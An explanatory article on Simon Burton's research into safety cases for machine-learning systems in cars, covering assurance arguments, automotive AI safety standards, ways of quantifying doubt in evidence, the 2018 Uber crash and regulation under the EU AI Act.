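# Simon Burton on Extending Safety Assurance from Cars to AI in General

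## What is a safety case, and why does Burton think machine learning strains it?

Simon Burton is a safety engineer who holds the Chair of Systems Safety at the University of York. He studies how the makers of a machine that relies on AI can show a sceptical outsider that it is safe enough to use. Industries with dangerous products, such as aviation and nuclear power, often use a safety case, which is a written argument for safety, backed by evidence, that an assessor can challenge. Burton thinks AI systems need one too, but that machine learning (ML), where a program's behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from hand-written rules, makes the argument much harder to complete. Most of his detailed work concerns AI inside physical machines, especially cars.

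Burton came to AI from safety engineering. After graduating in 1996, he wrote telecoms software, then began a doctorate in 1997 on the automated verification of safety-critical software, which he completed at York. He then spent two decades in the car industry. Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023) gives his last post there as Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at Bosch, and says he joined Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, in September 2020. "I don't necessarily consider myself a conventional ML researcher," he says in the portrait. By the time of the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), he held a chair at York and was business lead of the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. He was also running the ISO working group on AI safety in road vehicles and leading the project for its first standard, ISO PAS 8800.

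### An argument for a pedestrian detector

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Benjamin Herd define assurance, following an international standard, as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". An assurance argument sets out those grounds so that somebody else can audit them. It has a top claim, reasoning that splits it into smaller claims, evidence for each of those, and a list of assumptions. A safety case is an assurance argument whose top claim is about safety.

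Take a camera and a neural network that together detect pedestrians for a self-driving car. A stripped-down argument might run like this:

- Top claim: the residual risk from missed pedestrians (the risk that remains after all safety measures) is acceptable.
  - Sub-claim: the training images reflect the streets, weather and people that the car will meet. Evidence: a coverage report on the dataset, including rare and dangerous scenes.
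  - Sub-claim: the detector misses no more than an agreed share of the people within braking distance. Evidence: results on test images that the developers kept out of training.
  - Sub-claim: rain, blur and sensor noise do not push the miss rate above that limit. Evidence: the same tests with those disturbances added.
- Assumptions: the camera can resolve a person at 100 metres; radar catches some of what the camera misses; the car stays inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that its makers designed it for.

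A safety case depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose the manufacturer later fits a cheaper lens. The network hasn't changed, but all the test evidence came from the old camera, so the argument has to be revised. For the same reason, a good test score is not a safety case. A miss rate that is tolerable with an independent radar backing up the camera could be intolerable without one.

Real safety arguments are far larger, and engineers usually draw them in Goal Structuring Notation. These diagrams have boxes for claims ("goals"), for the strategies that split goals into sub-goals, and for evidence, with context and assumptions attached at the side. In *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018) drew one for a pedestrian detector. They started from the premise that an automated car can have no internal faults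 and still behave in ways its designers did not intend.

### Four principles plus one

In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), York researchers Hawkins, Habli and Kelly reduced the many competing software standards to four principles that a software safety case must cover, plus one that cuts across them, hence "4+1". They had ordinary software in mind. More recently, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, described gaps in assurance that engineers must close before autonomous AI systems reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. Burton's objections to current practice, made over several years in papers and interviews, match the five principles fairly well.

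The first principle is that developers must write safety requirements for the ways software can contribute to a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of "key bounce" in infusion pumps, where the software read one keystroke as several, so a nurse entering 10 mL an hour could get 100. The requirement is easy to write once somebody has thought of key bounce. Engineers look for such failures with systematic methods like fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

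For the pedestrian detector, the hazard is just as clear, but the requirement isn't. Developers would have to decide whether a child counts if only the legs show below a parked van, and from what distance, and whether a person on a bicycle is a pedestrian. Burton told the interviewer Hans-Thomas Hengl, in *I’ve always had a great affinity for research*, that developers use AI in situations where they "can't specify the function in detail". The reason for choosing ML therefore also makes the first principle hard to meet. Burton and Herd discuss this problem as a *semantic gap* between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. They trace the gap to an unpredictable environment, a complicated system, and the handover of decisions from a human who understood the context to a machine that doesn't.

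Next, engineers have to preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it into more detailed ones. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw and could not stop in time, and two of the 70 people on board died. The high-level rule sensibly barred spoilers and reverse thrust until the aircraft was on the ground. The software defined "on the ground" as, roughly, more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The software worked exactly as specified, but neither condition was met because the aircraft touched down tilted, on the wheels of one side, and those wheels skimmed over the water without spinning up.

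In conventional systems, engineers guard against this by tracing each detailed requirement back to its parent and checking that the two still mean the same thing in all real conditions. With a neural network, they can't trace requirements as far, because developers state what they want and then collect labelled images, which serve as the detailed specification. If hardly any of those images show a person in a wheelchair, the specification has a gap, and there is no written requirement that would reveal it to a reviewer.

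The third principle is that the software must meet its requirements. Engineers test it, review the code and sometimes prove properties mathematically, but these methods can miss faults even in ordinary code. Hawkins and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA probably lost because the descent engines shut down too early. Tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

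Machine learning weakens these tools further. A code review reveals little when the behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, and a test result is weaker evidence about similar cases. In *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, a 2018 University of York blog post from his time at Bosch, Burton gives the example of a network that might rate part of a video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human, it might rate the same object as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign. Someone who has tested an ordinary control function at 50 and 60 km/h can usually infer something about its behaviour at 55, but a correct result on the first frame doesn't support even that kind of inference about the next. Testers therefore have to estimate an error rate instead of relying on a pass or fail result, and no feasible amount of test driving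 would be enough by itself to determine that rate precisely.

The fourth principle concerns unintended hazardous behaviour. In 2005 the autopilot of a Boeing 777 out of Perth began to act dangerously. One accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But a restart erased the record of the failure, so when the backup accelerometer failed too, the software went back to using the broken one. Engineers hope to catch such behaviour by reviewing each design decision and asking what it could cause when something else goes wrong. They don't choose the features that a neural network learns, so they have far fewer design decisions to review.

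In the blog post, Burton proposes instead to start from known causes of poor performance and counter each one. These causes include an incomplete understanding of the environment, subtle differences between training and use, and too little data on critical situations. He would also run different sensors and different algorithms side by side and add plausibility checks, since a pedestrian in the middle of the picture should not vanish milliseconds later. This is sound engineering, but redundancy helps only where the sensors or algorithms fail for different reasons. Burton points out that engineers need a deep understanding of the weaknesses of each to know whether they do.

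The "+1" is that confidence in all this should be proportional to the software's share of the risk. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer had no backup, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised one, so engineers could accept less evidence for the software. Conventional standards apply this idea by setting graded levels and recommending methods for each. Burton and Herd wrote in 2023 that industry had no consensus on which methods were sufficient for ML. An assessor could therefore doubt the evidence itself as well as the result. This doubt is part of what Burton calls assurance uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether the argument is complete and valid.

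### From faults to insufficiencies

The car industry's standards have moved towards this problem in steps.

ISO 26262, the older standard, covers faults, meaning broken components, such as a camera cable, and design mistakes in the hardware or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The ratings combine into a level from A to D, which determines how rigorous the development has to be.

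Suppose the cable is fine and the code has no bugs, but the detector still misses a man in a grey coat against low winter sun. ISO 21448 covers this case. The detector has a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. The low sun is the *triggering condition*, the situation that exposes the weakness. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for unsafe scenarios and make them safe, and they try to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of. They must also state measurable criteria for acceptable risk. The framework suits ML well because trained networks typically fail this way, but it gives little specific guidance on how to build or check them.

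ISO PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is meant to fill that gap. The 172-page document came out in December 2024 and covers AI elements in series-production road vehicles, focusing mainly on machine learning. It addresses inadequate outputs as well as design errors and random hardware errors. It has a clause on assurance arguments, another on deriving safety requirements, and a long one on data, in which datasets get their own safety analysis, requirements and design, much as software would. "PAS" stands for Publicly Available Specification, a document that ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard.

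Development under PAS 8800 is iterative. A Fraunhofer IKS white paper applies the same life cycle to detecting people in industrial settings. Developers set safety requirements, collect data, choose an algorithm and evaluate its performance, then use an analysis of the errors to guide the next round. For example, if the detector misses people who are large and clear in the picture, and many of them are riding bicycles, the developers can add cyclists to the training data, change the network, or rely more on the radar. They may also find that their requirement didn't specify whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian, in which case they have to rewrite it. After each correction they test again, including on scenes the previous version handled well, because retraining can make the detector fail on those.

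ISO is splitting the full standard into a series. The first two parts are at the very start of drafting, as ISO registered them as new projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as ML. UNECE's *AI-Enabled Road Vehicles*, a paper filed with the UN body that oversees international vehicle regulations, gives 2029 as the date for ISO 8800.

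Meanwhile, the working group that Burton was convening in 2024 has two companion reports under way, both begun on 2 June 2026. One, listed as DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, is to work through examples. The other, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, bears directly on the lack of consensus about what evidence is good enough, and may matter more in practice than the definitions.

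### Why the requirements don't go away

A system that learns from examples still needs detailed requirements, even if it learns what a pedestrian looks like from plenty of driving data because nobody can write that down.

Burton's work suggests that systems using machine learning still need detailed safety requirements, and that machine learning makes it harder to argue that the list of requirements is complete. Someone still has to decide which missed detections matter, at what distance, and how much the rest of the car can compensate for. Without those decisions, nobody can judge whether a test set is adequate or an error rate is acceptable.

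How much machine learning complicates a safety case depends on the task. Burton and Herd point to a 2021 study by Burton and others that built a convincing and comprehensive safety argument for an ML function. Both the function and the learning method were simple, and the researchers could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. Burton and Herd report that experts still dispute whether anyone can make a convincing argument for camera-based obstacle detection in traffic. Learning itself seems to be less of a problem than the combination of an opaque model and an open-ended environment.

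Burton and colleagues propose to narrow the gap with causal models, which explicitly describe causes and effects in the environment and the system. Such a model might include the path from low sun to glare, reduced contrast and then missed detections. Engineers could then check whether a requirement covers each path, which tests completeness more rigorously than asking experts whether they can think of anything else. They could still miss any path that nobody had put into the model. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain however good the models get, and conclude that engineers must keep revising the argument and be open about how strong it is. Burton had already written in 2018 that a perfect argument would never be possible at design time, and that developers would have to monitor performance on the road for weaknesses in the trained function and wrong assumptions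 about the driving environment.

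## How does Burton measure doubt in a safety argument?

If some doubt remains in every safety argument for machine learning, an assessor needs to know how much there is and where it comes from. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd trace this doubt to its causes. The environment is too complex to describe fully, sensors observe it imperfectly, and the model that interprets the observations is opaque. As a result, developers specify the wrong thing or leave something out (a specification insufficiency), or the model performs worse than specified (a performance insufficiency). Either insufficiency leaves the assessor with doubt about the safety argument (assurance uncertainty).

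### From the street to the argument

Many specification insufficiencies begin with the semantic gap, which Burton and Herd attribute to the environment, the system and the handover of decisions from human to machine. The handover matters because people fill gaps in their instructions without noticing. A driver slows down when a ball rolls into the road because they know, without being told, that a child may follow it, but a machine doesn't start with that knowledge.

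In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) traces the chain of causes through to safety failures on the road. For example, a shortage of winter images leaves a weakness in the trained model, and low sun then triggers an error. The error becomes a safety failure only if later checks don't catch it. Engineers can intervene and collect evidence at each link. They can examine the training data, measure the weakness directly, or measure the share of errors that later checks catch.

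Burton states the safety requirement as a contract in which the model's output must satisfy certain guarantees for every input that satisfies the assumptions. No realistic perception model meets this requirement for every input, so he relaxes the contract to a probability. The inputs that satisfy the assumptions are weighted by how often each occurs in real use, and the weighted share with acceptable outputs must reach an agreed minimum.

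Developers don't know how often each input occurs in real use, so they count passes on test images and give every image the same weight. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. On a test set with 1% night images, it misses about 0.15% overall. In a car that meets a fifth of its pedestrians at night, it misses about 1.1%, roughly seven times the test rate. Burton and Herd treat not knowing how far the test rate is from the real one as a form of assurance uncertainty.

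Burton and Herd use a distinction from the economist Frank Knight to explain the purpose of assurance. Under certainty, a decision-maker knows the consequences of every option. Under risk, they don't know which outcome will occur, but they know the probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know what might happen but not how likely it is. Burton and Herd think assurance should let people decide under risk when certainty isn't available, and keep them from having to decide under uncertainty. For example, an acceptable miss rate of one in a thousand means little if nobody knows which conditions it applies to.

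A statistical confidence interval measures only part of the doubt in a safety argument. Burton and Herd borrow a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow, whose lowest levels cover random variation and the statistical confidence in a measurement. The higher levels cover doubt about whether the evidence is complete, and then doubt about whether anyone understands the situation well enough for a probability to mean much. A million test images can make the interval very narrow without reducing the doubt at the higher levels, for instance if the developers have misunderstood what counts as a pedestrian.

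### Context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd look for the weak points in a safety argument using a method that Hawkins and others published in 2011. The method keeps the safety argument separate from a second argument about how much confidence to place in the first. The second argument covers the context that the safety argument assumes, the evidence, and the inference from the evidence to the claim.

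Their pedestrian-recognition example includes an out-of-distribution detector, a component that tries to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. In the safety argument, the detector counts as protection against the network's errors.

- Context: the argument assumes that developers can say what an unfamiliar input is. But they can't do that well without a good definition of the familiar ones, and they don't have a complete account of what a pedestrian looks like.
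- Evidence: experiments may show that the detector catches most of the strange inputs in a test. Truly strange inputs are rare, though, so developers may have to make synthetic ones, which may not resemble those on the road.
- Inference: even a very good detector may not make the car much safer. Perhaps most dangerous misses involve ordinary-looking people in ordinary streets.

These doubts call for different remedies. More synthetic images could improve the evidence, but they wouldn't show that unfamiliar inputs cause many of the dangerous errors. Burton and Herd suggest targeted experiments and a systematic safety analysis for that. Their suggestions for the difficulty of defining a pedestrian include changing the task so that the system detects all obstacles, human or not. Developers then no longer need a complete definition of a person. They could also restrict where the car drives, or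 keep collecting observations after deployment.

### Why not just test more?

Test driving looks like a way around these difficulties, because the car meets the real environment and nobody has to model it. The problem is how much driving it takes. Suppose developers want to show that their car averages at least 3.85 million km between collisions. If collisions occur at random at exactly that average rate, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−n / 3.85 million). For 95% confidence, the developers need a distance that such a car would complete without a collision only 5% of the time:

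n = −ln(0.05) × 3.85 million km ≈ 11.5 million km

The figure sometimes appears as 11.6 million. One collision during testing raises the required distance to about 18 million km. For rarer and more serious accidents, the distance grows in proportion to the target. Strictly speaking, the result also applies only to the software version the developers tested, in the mix of conditions it met. If they retrain the network, they need to justify counting the earlier kilometres as evidence.

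Burton points out that testing alone could give a suitable estimate if every input were equally likely to cause a failure and the sample were large enough. But learned models fail more on some inputs than on others, so he treats the measured failure rate as only one of four categories of safety evidence. The other three cover the model's weaknesses and the measures taken against them in design and operation. For example, testers who know that a detector fails mainly in low sun know where to look and can extrapolate more easily from what they find.

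Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing needed. In a two-out-of-three system, three channels vote and the majority wins. As a simplification, each kilometre counts as one trial, and each channel fails in a fraction p of the trials. If the channels fail independently, any given pair fails together in p² of the trials. There are three pairs, so the vote is wrong in about 3p² of them. To get one wrong vote per 3.85 million km, each channel can fail no more than once per 3,400 km. About 10,200 failure-free kilometres are enough to show that, less than a thousandth of the distance needed without redundancy.

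But if one in every hundred channel failures affects all three channels at once, perhaps because of fog, the reduction drops to about a hundredfold. Driving 10,000 km won't reveal much about rare failures that the channels share.

### Working out an opinion

A confidence interval accounts for the number of tests, but not for wrong labels or a supplier who claims without proof that a dataset is representative. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, include doubts like these using subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use the same logic to connect measurements to the safety requirements they are supposed to support.

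Subjective logic represents what somebody thinks of a claim as an *opinion* with four numbers:

- Belief (b) is the weight of evidence for the claim.
- Disbelief (d) is the weight of evidence against it.
- Uncertainty (u) is the weight that the evidence doesn't commit either way.
- The base rate (a) is the probability assigned before any evidence, often 0.5 for a yes-or-no question.

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. The expected probability is b + a × u, so a base rate of 0.5 counts half the uncertainty in the claim's favour. With r passes and s failures, the formulas are:

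b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 acts like one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure. With no tests, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as results come in.

Suppose a pedestrian detector must have a recall of at least 98%, which means finding at least 98% of pedestrians. In 40,000 test cases it finds 39,800 and misses 200, so its measured recall is 99.5%. The opinion is b = 39,800 / 40,002 = 0.99495, d = 0.00500 and u = 0.00005. On these results alone, the detector easily meets the 98% requirement.

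The result is only as good as the labels, however. An audit of 1,000 labels finds three wrong ones. The same formulas turn this into an opinion about the labels, with a belief of 997 / 1,002 = 0.99501. Herd and Burton then apply *trust discounting*, which multiplies both the belief and the disbelief about the detector by the belief in the labels. Whatever is left over becomes uncertainty:

- b = 0.99501 × 0.99495 = 0.98999
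- d = 0.99501 × 0.00500 = 0.00497
- u = 1 − 0.98999 − 0.00497 = 0.00504

Disbelief goes down slightly because bad labels make the test weaker evidence both for and against the detector. They aren't evidence that the detector is worse than it seemed.

The supplier also says that the images are 99.5% representative of the intended roads, but nobody has checked. We could enter this claim as a belief of 0.99, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.01, because these give an expected value of 99.5% when the base rate is 0.5. Discounting again then multiplies the detector's belief and disbelief by 0.99.

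| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| After the label audit | 0.98999 | 0.00497 | 0.00504 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| After the supplier's claim | 0.98009 | 0.00493 | 0.01499 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates, and the bounds are the lower ends of the central 95% intervals of these distributions. The final expected recall is still above the 98% target, but its lower bound is well below it. Multiplying 99.5%, 99.7% and 99.5% would give 98.71%, which is close to the final expected value but doesn't measure the spread.

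The final opinion is about as uncertain as one based on 131 perfectly trustworthy test cases, although the developers ran 40,000. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce this uncertainty. Even an unlimited number would leave it at about 0.015, because nearly all of it comes from the labels and the supplier. The lower bound was still just above the target after the label audit, so the developers should next check whether the images are representative.

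Herd and Burton ran a similar analysis on a real network that recognises German traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Accounting for the small sample gave a lower bound on recall of 95.6%. They then discounted for calibration, which is how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy, and the bound fell to 94%. They also tried different assumptions about how much of the specified driving environment the dataset covered. Assuming 90% coverage, the lower bound was only 70%.

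Doubt about a safety case's assumptions can be measured in the same way. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) splits the top claim into two cases. If the assumptions hold, for example because the camera works normally and the weather is within specification, the network must recognise every construction sign. If they don't hold, the system must detect this and switch the function off. Suppose, in ordinary probabilities, that the assumptions hold 95% of the time, the system behaves safely in 98% of those cases, and the switch-off works in 90% of the rest. The overall probability of safe behaviour is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 97.6%. Herd and colleagues do this calculation with opinions, so weak evidence for the switch-off also increases the uncertainty about the top claim.

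### Are these numbers any good?

One objection is that somebody had to choose these numbers. The belief of 0.99 in the supplier's claim, for example, was not measured. Another assessor with the same 40,000 test results might be more suspicious, choose 0.9 and leave the rest uncertain. Expected recall then falls to 94.3%, and the detector misses its target even on average. A more optimistic assessor with the same results could keep 0.99 but raise the base rate for recall from 0.5 to 0.9, which lifts expected recall to 99.4%.

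Burton and Herd acknowledge that methods for combining confidence values are "themselves subject to uncertainty and subjective judgement". They say a robust argument needs both numbers and qualitative reasoning. Herd and Burton add that further empirical work must show how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, a "95% bound" from discounted opinions doesn't carry the same guarantee as one from a properly random sample.

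Doubt can be expressed qualitatively through a *dialectic argument*, which records counter-claims inside the safety case. For example, a reviewer might challenge the claim that the dataset is representative by noting that the supplier collected nearly all the images in summer. The developers can answer with a breakdown by month, collect winter images, or restrict the car to summer conditions. If they do none of these, the challenge stays in the safety case, where the next assessor will see it. From a belief of 0.99 alone, that assessor would learn how much somebody trusted the supplier, but not what might be wrong with the images.

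Herd and Burton describe an earlier method, by Goodenough and others, that turns the counter-claims into a score by counting how many of the known reasons for doubting a claim the developers have eliminated. If they have dealt with three out of five, the score is 3/5, but this does not mean that the claim is 60% likely to be true. The two remaining doubts might be trivial, or either of them might be enough to invalidate the argument. The score also leaves out any doubts that nobody has thought of.

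Leaving doubt out of a risk estimate is also a subjective choice. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments*, want risk assessments to include the possibility that the safety assessment is wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the assessment was badly wrong. Suppose an argument supports a failure rate of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and the true rate is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million. An assessor who reports one in a million in effect puts the chance of a flaw at zero, which is probably less accurate than 1%.

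So the objection is a strong reason not to use the final percentage as a pass mark, at least when it depends on a guess like the supplier's 0.99, but a much weaker reason not to use the calculation to decide what to investigate. The suspicious assessor and the optimist disagree about whether the detector meets its target, but the supplier's claim is the largest source of uncertainty for both. They could settle much of their disagreement by comparing a random sample of the supplier's images with the roads where the car will drive.

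## What does Burton want from regulators and the EU AI Act?

Burton wants regulators to allow automated systems into use only as fast as the safety arguments for them improve. He also wants regulators to keep checking those arguments and their own rules for as long as the systems are in use. He set out most of the detail with John McDermid, who then directed York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) is mainly about automated driving and does not address general AI.

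### Failures across three layers

The proposals rest on a view of safety that Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, applied to cars. They sort the influences on safety into three layers:

- Technical and human factors: the machine, its safety analysis, and the people who use it, supervise it or happen to be in its way.
- Management and operations: how companies design, run and maintain the machine, including the work of their suppliers.
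- Regulation and governance: the laws, standards and incentives that express how much residual risk society will accept.

A *systemic failure* is a failure of the whole system that arises from interactions between its parts, or between the system and its environment. A broken part may contribute, but it isn't enough to explain the failure.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a dual carriageway. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times, and it started predicting her path afresh each time the classification changed. It determined 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid a collision. Engineers had designed it not to brake in that situation, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had assumed that an attentive safety driver would take over, but the driver was looking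 at her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's pre-installed emergency braking to keep it from conflicting with the system under test.

US investigators named the driver's inattention as the most probable cause. Burton and colleagues examine why so much depended on her attention. The engineers were relying on her, but Uber had weak procedures for assessing risk and did little to stop its drivers from growing complacent. Arizona's transport department oversaw the tests ineffectively, so the state was in effect relying on the company.

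Leaving the emergency braking on, a purely technical fix, might have saved the pedestrian in the Tempe crash, but Uber decided to switch it off and Arizona's oversight didn't catch this. The crash is consistent with Burton and McDermid's conclusion that technical measures alone cannot make the residual risk of such systems tolerable. It is a weak test of the framework, though, because investigators had already identified the failings at Uber and in Arizona.

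Burton and colleagues also used the framework before any accident had happened, which is a better test of it. They looked at Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which Britain was then preparing to allow on motorways. On a British smart motorway, a red X over a lane means that vehicles must leave it. The regulations for lane-keeping systems did not address these signs or require the car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with the regulations and continue down a closed lane, perhaps leading human drivers to do the same. Nothing in the car would be broken, and a test based only on those regulations would not reveal the problem.

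### Deciding what may go on the road

Burton and McDermid want approval to depend partly on *systematic task complexity*, or how hard it is to model everything that matters about a task and the conditions in which the system performs it. A regulator would ask how confidently anyone can specify safe behaviour, how unpredictable the technology is, and whether engineers could work out what went wrong after an incident. It would also ask whether suitable test methods exist and whether monitoring would reveal a growing risk.

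They contrast a system that reads traffic signs and warns the driver about the speed limit with one that recognises pedestrians for automated driving in a city. Recognising pedestrians is harder because there is no official catalogue of them, as there is for traffic signs, and because there may be nobody ready to correct the car, whereas a driver can ignore a wrong speed warning. Herd and Burton's traffic-sign experiment showed that even the easier task isn't trivial.

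There is no agreed scale for task complexity yet, so Burton and McDermid expect regulators to compare new systems with familiar ones. For example, safety measures that work for lane keeping in good weather on well-mapped roads might carry over to an overtaking assistant, if its developers can argue that the complexity is similar. This gives a regulator a good reason to demand more evidence for a harder task but no way to work out how much more, and manufacturers will naturally prefer comparisons that favor their systems.

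Standards take years to write, so a regulator will often face a system that no standard fully covers. Burton and McDermid describe three choices:

- Apply existing standards, if necessary by restricting what the system does or where it operates until the standards fit.
- Accept an equivalent. The manufacturer has to show, with a safety case, that other measures keep the residual risk as low as existing standards would.
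- Prohibit the system if no standard applies and nobody has justified an alternative.

They concede that the third choice "might seem draconian" and describe it as perhaps the ultimate sanction.

The second choice resembles the outcome-based regulation that Burton had recommended in *Automated driving and safety* (2021), in which rules stipulate what manufacturers must argue but not how they argue it. For the red X, such a rule might require the car to respond safely to a closed lane. The manufacturer could then use a camera, a radio signal from the road or a timely handover to the driver. Rules like this don't go out of date as quickly as a prescribed camera test. But officials need more expertise to judge each new argument, and Burton and colleagues listed insufficient competence among the causes of Arizona's loss of regulatory control.

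In a 2026 paper, Burton said that deployment cannot wait for complete regulation. This is compatible with the third choice, because a manufacturer can make a convincing safety case without a dedicated standard. The harder problem is that manufacturers need experience on the road to strengthen their safety cases, but need a strong safety case before they can get that experience.

In *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, a set of slides for a systems engineering webinar, Burton (2022) recommended widening a system's functions and operating conditions step by step while watching for early signs of rising risk. He had accepted in 2021 that this would limit how fast such systems reach the market. A staged approach makes sense, particularly where the first stage can do little harm, as with a slow delivery robot. But the car in Tempe was on a supervised trial, and Burton and McDermid don't say how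 much doubt is too much for a first stage.

### Watching the system, the argument and the rules

Regulators can't settle whether a system is safe enough when they approve it, partly because the targets are so demanding. Burton and McDermid mention a European target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one in ten million hours. By the same calculation as for collisions, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without such an event. A thousand test cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years. A hundred thousand customers' cars driving one hour a day would need about ten months, but their owners and everyone around them would bear the risk in the meantime.

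Burton and McDermid therefore like a 2022 proposal from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. One authority would examine the safety case before approving deployment, and a separate in-use regulator would then compare the accident rate with the target. If one manufacturer missed the target, the regulator could work with it on its evidence and vehicles. If all manufacturers missed it by similar amounts, the technical rules would probably need changing.

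They extend this idea to all three layers. Suppose a city legalises rental e-scooters, which a car's safety case had assumed would be rare:

- On the road, the car meets more objects that it can't classify. It slows down, or a human supervisor takes over. Burton and McDermid call automatic adjustments like this *dynamic safety management*.
- At the manufacturer, engineers notice that supervisors are intervening more often and trace this to the scooters. They reopen the safety case, run new tests and keep the cars out of the city centre until they have the results. This is *continuous assurance*.
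- At the regulator, officials see the same pattern in reports from several manufacturers. They add scooters to the approval tests and require cars already in use to qualify again. This is *continuous regulation*.

This depends on having something useful to measure. Accident counts are lagging indicators, since they rise only after people have been hurt. Regulators would rather have leading indicators, which rise beforehand, but Burton and McDermid admit that these "cannot be defined so easily" and need more research. Some may become apparent only when engineers look back at how a system behaved. Burton and McDermid also warn that a complex system can change state so suddenly that simple monitoring reacts too late.

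The candidates they suggest include the number of human interventions, software updates and changes to the safety case across a fleet. Each is ambiguous. Fewer interventions could mean that the car has improved or that its supervisors have stopped paying attention, as the driver in Tempe had. Frequent updates could reflect a poor product or a conscientious manufacturer. If regulators treated them as a warning sign, companies would have a reason to put off useful updates.

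This is a serious weakness in the second of the three choices. Burton and McDermid accept that some assurance uncertainty remains when a regulator approves an equivalent, and they want deployment conditions and monitoring to compensate for it. Monitoring that mostly registers crashes does little to compensate. Until someone shows that leading indicators work, regulators have better reason to restrict where a system may operate than to trust that they will notice trouble in time.

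### The AI Act as a draft and as law

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Burton and McDermid wrote about it in January 2023. They expected automated driving to count as high-risk but to remain under vehicle law, which lawmakers would have to write with the Act's requirements in mind.

Burton and McDermid also saw a gap between the requirements for trustworthy AI and technical criteria for testing them. They took these requirements, which include transparency, human oversight and technical robustness, from ethics guidelines that an EU expert group had published in 2019, rather than from the wording of the draft Act. An engineer can't test whether a pedestrian detector is "robust" until somebody specifies which disturbances it must withstand and how many misses are acceptable. They wanted regulations and standards for each sector to supply such criteria.

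Burton does not appear to have published a view on the Act since its adoption in 2024. On 12 November 2026 he gave a two-part talk on assurance under uncertainty. The abstract, published in Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance for AI Systems*, covers the limits of older safety standards and the use of "dynamic risk indicators" but does not mention the Act. His 2023 comments can be compared with the final law, but they should not be read as his judgment of it because he made them before it was adopted.

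He and McDermid were largely right about cars. In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the type-approval regulations among the product laws that the Act builds on. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products. The main high-risk requirements reach vehicles through amendments to the sector laws. Springlex's *Article 104 Amendment to Regulation (EU) No 168/2013* contains the amendment for two- and three-wheeled vehicles. It provides that the requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts certain further rules, which is a looser obligation than having to comply with them.

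The application dates have moved. The EU amended the Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, signed on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026, the position is now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
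| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I |

Cars fall under Section B of Annex I, so the high-risk requirements will not apply to them directly, even in August 2028. Carmakers have to watch for changes to vehicle law instead. That law already contains some of what Burton wants. Burton and McDermid describe the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles as combining scenario tests with an assessment of the safety concept, checks on simulation tools and reporting from vehicles in service.

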